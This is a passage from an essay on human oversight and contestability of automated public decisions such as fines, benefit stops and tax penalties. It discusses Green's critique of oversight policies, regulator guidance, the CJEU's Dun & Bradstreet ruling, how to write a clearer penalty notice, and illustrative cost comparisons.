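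Public authorities face the same temptation. With the same appeal rate, an authority that collects $200 for each wrong fine can expect to keep $186 on average. Sending the money to a general fund weakens the incentive, though a government that needs revenue may still set targets. Targets can do harm even when staff gain nothing from them. The EDPS reports that performance targets in Australia's Robodebt programme put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and that this influenced many employees to process notices without proper review.

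### Green's objection

Green doubts that better-designed review can justify these systems. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and documents about two American risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and he finds that they usually don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk tools, but frequently to detain people the tools had recommended for release. None of the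 seven policies defines meaningful involvement precisely, and the measures they suggest, such as explanations, often either fail to improve decisions or make them worse.

Green also objects that human oversight protects the agency more than the public. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the officials who chose to use such a system should answer for it.

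He accepts that better design, including having reviewers judge first, may improve oversight. But he doubts that it can fully solve the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms for being more accurate than people and then ask people to check them. He also sees a contradiction in what agencies want. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. If the score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. Even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust system just, and would only make it easier to defend.

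Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it for important decisions. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the more discretion a decision needs, and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller its role should be. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, first testing members of the public in a laboratory and then the officials who would do the job. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring those officials.

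The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do with new regulations.

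### Do the regulators answer him?

The EDPS largely agrees with Green. It cites him in its conclusion, accepts that human oversight can't repair a fundamentally flawed system, and supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. But its paper is practical guidance, so an authority can ignore these suggestions.

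Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should assess every decision before the authority applies it, while she can still affect the outcome. She should have the power to change the decision, understand the system and its limitations, and consider the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough, so an authority that reviews only doubtful flags would have to treat the remaining decisions as automated and offer the safeguards that go with them.

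Green could reply that a reviewer can meet all these conditions and still miss most of the mistakes, because none of the conditions concerns her results. The ICO's audit advice comes closer to his standard because it calls for a documented test plan with target accuracy rates, but the organisation reports the results to its senior managers, not to the public. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) finds that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

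The draft may also leave a gap for simple penalty software, because it says that a system that only applies a rule that a person has set may not be making a decision of its own. An authority could then argue that a program that issues fines under fixed rules needs none of the safeguards, although the draft lists issuing a fine among decisions with legal effect. The final wording could settle this. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, but in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

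Green's doubts about reviewers are strongest for predictions. A person who checks a risk score has to judge something that hasn't happened yet, often with less data than the software used. A camera reviewer has an easier job because she can see in the photograph that the seat is empty. Queensland's reviewers rejected most of what the software flagged, so it makes little sense to describe them as weaker judges checking a more accurate machine. But nobody has published their catch rate.

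Planted flags could supply the evidence Green asks for. Before launch, an authority could run the whole process on cases with known answers and publish the catch rate, the share of right flags that reviewers cancelled, and the results for different groups. An inquiry like the one New South Wales held on its phone cameras in 2019 would be well placed to examine those numbers. Elected members would then at least have to defend a known error rate, though public approval wouldn't guarantee a good decision, since voters may welcome fines or benefit cuts that fall on other people. A benefits office that gave its reviewers a fraud score and no file would probably do badly in such a test. Under Green's proposal, it would then have to improve the review or do without the score.

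## What must a system provide so that people can understand and contest its decisions?

Some wrong penalties will get past even a careful early reviewer. The person who receives the notice may be the only one who can spot the mistake, because she often knows things that no reviewer could, such as the day she left a job. But she can use that knowledge only if the authority tells her what it thinks she did and why it thinks so.

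In 1974 a US federal appeals court ruled that a notice violated due process because it didn't tell people why an agency had reduced their benefits. The omission was worse because people tend to assume that a government agency is right. In 1988 the same court objected to computer-generated notices that didn't tell claimants they had broken a rule of thumb. The law professor Danielle Citron cites both rulings in *Technological Due Process* (2008) to argue that automation was making an old problem worse.

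### What reasons are for

Reasons help people find errors. If an authority stops a woman's benefits because of "unreported income", she can only deny it. If it names the employer and the month, she can reply that she never worked there. Reasons also help a tribunal, which can test them against the evidence and the law instead of guessing how the authority reached its result. The state also owes people an explanation when it takes their money, even if its decision is right.

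Having to give reasons can also make officials more careful, since someone who writes out why they concluded that a claimant committed fraud may notice that the file doesn't support it. This effect is weaker when software fills in the same template thousands of times, but writing the template still gives someone a chance to catch a bad rule. If a manager in Michigan had been asked to approve the sentence "We assumed that you earned the same amount every week", she might have questioned whether that was true.

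Citron wrote about American benefit systems that made such checks nearly impossible. Colorado's system, CBMS, made staff record whether people seeking food stamps were "beggars", although neither federal nor state policy required the question. The system kept no record of how it reached its decisions. A homeless woman it turned down couldn't tell whether someone had entered a wrong fact or a programmer had invented a rule.

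Citron proposed an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind every small decision the software makes, and who entered the facts. The agency could use that record to write its notices. She worried that hearing officers would presume the computer was right, so she wanted agencies to teach them about automation bias and require them to explain in detail why they had relied on the software.

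Examining software is expensive, and Citron noticed that the *Mathews* test understates its value. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to find out why a program stopped one claimant's benefits, and the mistake cost her $5,000. A court that considers only her case will refuse to order the examination. But if the same fault would have cost 200 people $5,000 each, fixing it prevents $1 million of harm, and applying the correction to each further case costs almost nothing.

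Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals need a right to contest decisions about themselves, in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems. They classify such rights in two ways. The first is whether the law sets a precise rule, such as a reply within 30 days, or a looser standard, such as a reply within a reasonable time. The second is whether it guarantees only a procedure or also defines when the person should win.

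One of their case studies is the American law on disputed credit card charges, which lets a cardholder who writes to the card company within 60 days withhold the disputed amount while the company investigates. The company has at most 90 days to finish. The same terms would often help someone who has been wrongly given a traffic fine. Looser standards are easier to adapt to new technology, but for routine penalties fixed deadlines are better, because people without lawyers can see whether the authority has met them.

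### Building a system that people can challenge

An authority can't add all this after the software is running, because it can't supply reasons the software never recorded. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, therefore argues for contestability by design, which means that designers provide for challenges at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his minimum requirement that affected people and third parties be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in a decision.

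Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research on the subject and turned it into a framework. It has five features:

- built-in limits on what the system can do alone;
- controls that let people correct or override its decisions;
- explanations;
- a way to request human review;
- tools that let outsiders examine the system.

The framework also covers how organisations develop and run a system, for example by involving affected people early and monitoring results after launch. Its proposals are well organised but unproven, and Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as a starting point for testing.

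Two of their points matter especially for penalties. The person who answers a challenge needs the power to change the decision and more information than the software provides. The authority also needs a log of the inputs, the rules and the state of the model at the time of each decision. Suppose it issues a fine in April and updates its software in June. A reviewer who reruns the case in August may get a different result, and without the log she can't tell whether the software was wrong in April or has changed since. Victoria's transport department would have had this difficulty during the months when it couldn't be certain which version its cameras were running.

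Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which makes recommendations for government systems, adds that people must be able to raise facts the software didn't take into account. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", people shouldn't be limited to the program's factors when proving it. The same principle would let the young woman in New South Wales explain that she was passing the phone to her friend, even though the software had no category for that.

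### Rewriting a penalty notice

Many explanations are too general to help people contest a decision. In a scenario from *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a loan applicant learns that a bank's AI system turned her down because of her credit score and financial history. She knows which kinds of information counted against her, but not which entry to dispute.

A benefits authority could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings for the remaining eight weeks. If she received $300 a week in benefits for those eight weeks and the authority then accused her of fraud, a bare notice might read: "Our records show that you failed to report earnings. You owe $2,400 plus a penalty of $9,600. You may appeal within 30 days."

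She knows that she reported everything, but not what she has to disprove. The authority could write this instead:

| Part | What the authority could write | Mistake it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | "You cannot receive benefits for a week in which you earn $450 or more. The penalty applies only if you gave false information on purpose." | The authority has treated an honest mistake as fraud |
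| The facts and their source | "Lake Street Bakery reported paying you $6,500 from January to March. You reported no earnings for the last eight weeks." | The wages belong to someone else, or the amount is wrong |
| The calculation | "We divided $6,500 by 13 weeks and assumed that you earned $500 in each." | She earned it all in five weeks |
| The evidence | "We enclose the bakery's report and your claim forms." | The report gives a total for the quarter and doesn't show what she earned in any week |
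| The machine's role | "Software compared these records and prepared this decision. No official has contacted you or the bakery." | Nobody has looked for evidence that she meant to deceive |
| Who can change it | "The Benefit Review Office can cancel the debt and the penalty. Call this number to speak to an officer who can decide." | The accusation is wrong for a reason the form has no box for |
| How to reply | "Tell us your last day of work by phone, post or online. If you have no payslip, we will ask the bakery." | The records lack a date that would clear her |
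| What happens meanwhile | "We will not collect any money until an officer has answered you." | None, but she keeps her money while the authority looks for one |
| The log | "Quote case number 4417. Our record shows the data and the version of the rule that we used." | The same fault has affected other people |

The line about the calculation would probably help her most. She doesn't need to understand the software to see that she didn't earn $500 in a week when she had no job. Michigan's questionnaire didn't include the agency's reasons for suspecting people of fraud. A line like the one about the calculation would have given thousands of claimants there something specific to deny.

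Notices for other penalties need different details. A notice about a phone offence should list the exceptions next to the photograph, because a provisional driver may not know that the rule lets her pass a phone to a passenger. A bus-stop ticket should give the exact spot and the source of the parking restriction, so that the driver can go back and compare the map with the sign.

The line about the machine's role has to be accurate. If an officer glanced at the case for five seconds, the authority shouldn't write that an officer "reviewed the evidence". It could write that an officer checked the name and the amount but didn't contact the employer, so the claimant knows what nobody has looked into yet.

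### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation, and the CJEU set out what that right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had relied on.

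In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that CK was entitled to more information. The company sent nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough. A second Austrian court then appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

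The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and clear. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the assessment it had used differed from the score it had sent her.

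The word "actually" matters in that ruling because an organisation can easily write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what its software did. The person who receives the explanation has no way to know this, but a reviewer with access to the log can compare the explanation with what the software did.

The court's suggestion about different data describes what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far such explanations help people contest decisions. They are most useful when the dispute is about a fact. A claimant who is told "You would owe nothing if you had stopped work in the fifth week" knows exactly what to prove. If a driver is fined for holding a phone but argues that the rule allowed it, the dispute is about the rule, and a counterfactual explanation is much less useful. "You would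 not have received a fine if you had not held a phone" is true but doesn't help the driver's case. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, argues that people need to know both how the model works and why it reached the particular decision.

The CJEU also ruled that if a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. These rules matter for public enforcement because a contractor often owns the software.

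The ruling has limits as a model for penalties. It concerns the right of access when decisions are fully automated under Article 22, and the person has to ask for the explanation. EU or national law can also restrict the right for certain purposes. The ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's case, while people usually have about a month to appeal against a penalty. An authority should therefore put the explanation in the notice rather than wait for a request.

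### When the reasons arrive only after an appeal

Public authorities usually have their own duty to give reasons, but its strength and timing vary. De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares experts' predictions of how an invented case would end in ten countries and the EU. In the case, a taxpayer is accused of fraud and ordered to pay more tax and a penalty because a data-mining program flagged him. The tax authority gives no other reason, although his income and tax were the same as the year before.

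The taxpayer could challenge the penalty in all five countries, but on different grounds. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, a court would annul it because the authority had given no reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the authority's main problem would be a lack of proof. A Dutch tax authority can supply missing reasons during the internal review that must come before any court case, so the taxpayer may get an explanation and still owe the penalty. A German authority that lacks evidence can't repair its case by adding reasons.

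De Bellis finds that automation is changing when authorities give reasons. With rare exceptions, they used to explain a decision when they made it. For automated decisions, an official increasingly gives the explanation later, during the internal review, in an exchange with the person affected. She sees this review as the stage where a human can explain and correct what the software did.

That exchange can produce better reasons than a template, because the official is answering a particular objection. But it comes too late for anyone who needs the reasons to decide whether to object. A claimant who can't tell why she owes $12,000 may assume the authority knows something she has forgotten, and so never object and never get the explanation. The first notice should contain enough information to let her object, and the official can add detail later.

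### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Most of the relevant experiments test people who use a machine's advice, not people a machine has penalised. They offer little support for explanations in general, but more for showing people evidence. In the five experiments mentioned earlier, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made the answer easy to check. By that standard, the calculation in the rewritten notice should help, since the claimant can compare it with her own memory, but a list of 40 weighted factors probably wouldn't.

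More detail can even make a system's mistakes harder to notice. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

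People may also accept a reason that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to go ahead of people waiting for a photocopier. When the researchers had a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". When the researchers had many pages, the empty reason made no difference. People may examine a penalty more closely because it is a large demand, but a driver who can halve a fine by paying quickly has an incentive to accept whatever reason she gets.

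The design of a letter can affect whether people claim money the state owes them. Saurabh Bhargava and Day Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax service to send new letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. More people claimed when the letters were simpler or showed the amount at stake more clearly. The result supports short notices with the important facts at the top, although claiming a credit is easier than disputing an accusation. The tax service also wanted people to reply, whereas an authority that issues fines would usually prefer that people pay without disputing them.

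Offering an appeal doesn't guarantee that people will feel fairly treated. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of appealing against Facebook's decisions to remove content. None made people consider the decisions fairer, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. The study did not measure whether appeals succeeded.

An authority could test whether a better notice helps innocent people appeal and win by sending the new notice to a random half of the people it penalises and the old one to the rest. It would then investigate a random sample from both groups to find the wrong penalties, and count how many of those people had appealed and won. If 1.7% of penalties were wrong, it would have to investigate about 5,900 to find 100 wrong ones, which would take one person a little over a year at 20 minutes each. A hundred cases would be enough to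 detect a large improvement, such as a rise from 7% to 27% in the share who appealed and won, but not a small one.

A laboratory test would be cheaper. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people receive both correct and incorrect AI verdicts on factual claims, with one of two kinds of explanation or none, and can open the evidence themselves. An authority could do the same with correct and incorrect penalty notices, and count how many incorrect notices volunteers challenge under each layout. It would still need the real trial, because volunteers with nothing to lose may read more calmly than someone who has just received a $12,000 bill.

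### Evasion, and who does the work

Authorities sometimes refuse to explain a system because people could use the information to avoid detection. The Dutch government made this argument about SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, when it refused to disclose the risk model. According to De Bellis, the court in The Hague didn't order disclosure. But it held that without the information it couldn't judge whether the intrusion into people's private lives was justified, and in 2020 it declared the underlying legislation invalid.

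The argument is reasonable for the method that selects cases. If a tax office's filter ignores deductions below €500, publishing the threshold would encourage people to claim €499. The argument is much weaker for the evidence in a case the authority has already decided. Showing a driver her photograph doesn't help her evade the camera, and telling the claimant that her wages came from Lake Street Bakery doesn't teach anyone how to commit fraud. French tax law makes a similar distinction: taxpayers can see the documents the authority holds against them but probably couldn't get the source code of a fraud-detection program.

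The distinction fails when the score is the only evidence. An authority that accuses a claimant of fraud because a secret model gave her 87 out of 100 can't show her the evidence without explaining the model. It should then find other evidence, such as payroll records, or drop the accusation. Idaho cited trade secrets when it refused access to a program that calculated disabled adults' Medicaid benefits. De Bellis reports that a US federal court found the refusal unconstitutional and required the state to provide someone to help people challenge the results.

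Alfrink and colleagues warn that appeals can shift the burden onto individuals. Giving good reasons for a decision doesn't remove that risk and may make it look acceptable. In the earlier example, 170 of 10,000 fines were wrong. If each wrongly fined driver spends two hours gathering evidence and writing a reply, that comes to 340 hours, fewer than the 500 hours officials would need to check every fine for three minutes. But people who did nothing wrong do all of that work unpaid, and those who can't spare the two hours lose the money they were fined.

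An authority can do some of this work itself, for example by asking the bakery for the claimant's last day of employment instead of making her find an old payslip. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting people talk directly to the person who will decide their case and letting third parties represent them. They also propose publishing the outcomes of individual appeals, so that people can recognise their own problem in someone else's case. Organisations may still be unable to help in court. De Bellis finds that in France, Germany, the UK and China, an association of unemployed people would probably have no standing to join a case about a biased fraud program.

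### Can good reasons replace early review?

Suppose an authority stops 100,000 people's benefits, 500 of them wrongly. With a bare notice, 10% of the people wrongly affected appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, as in the earlier illustration. Now suppose, optimistically, that a better notice raises those figures to 30% and 90%, and that an early reviewer would catch 60% of the mistakes.

| | Wrongly lose benefits | Get them back on appeal | Never get them back |
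| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare notice | 500 | 35 | 465 |
| Better notice | 500 | 135 | 365 |
| Early review and bare notice | 200 | 14 | 186 |
| Early review and better notice | 200 | 54 | 146 |

The better notice nearly quadruples the number of successful appeals, but most of the wrongly affected people still never get their benefits back. Early review protects more of them, before they lose anything. The notice then helps people the reviewer missed.

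Better notices also have a cost, because they may encourage guilty drivers to appeal. For the illustrative $200 fine, the improvement in the table would raise the share of wrongly fined drivers who win an appeal from 7% to 27%. Each win prevents $160 of harm, because $40 remains even after a refund, so the average gain is $32 per wrong fine. After the authority spends $12 on the extra appeals, the net saving is $20 per wrong fine, or $3,400 if 170 of 10,000 fines were wrong. If better notices also led an extra 1% of guilty drivers to appeal, handling those appeals would cost about $5,900. But better notices could easily reduce appeals from guilty drivers, since a clear photograph of a driver holding a phone may persuade her to pay. Authorities should measure the effect before using it as a reason to put less information in notices.

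Which safeguard works better also depends on the mistake. An early reviewer can cancel a flag triggered by a wallet before the driver hears about it, but a notice that mentions the exceptions works better when the software has blurred out the driver's passenger. Finding a fault in software like Horizon requires a log and someone with the skill and authority to examine it.

An authority can achieve part of what early review does by sending its reasons before the penalty takes effect and waiting for an answer. The 135 people in the table who successfully objected would then keep their benefits throughout. For a small fine with clear evidence, this may be enough if wrong fines are rare and the driver can reply without losing a discount. For a benefit stop, it would still leave 365 people without income they were entitled to, including some who would not have read even a well-written notice.
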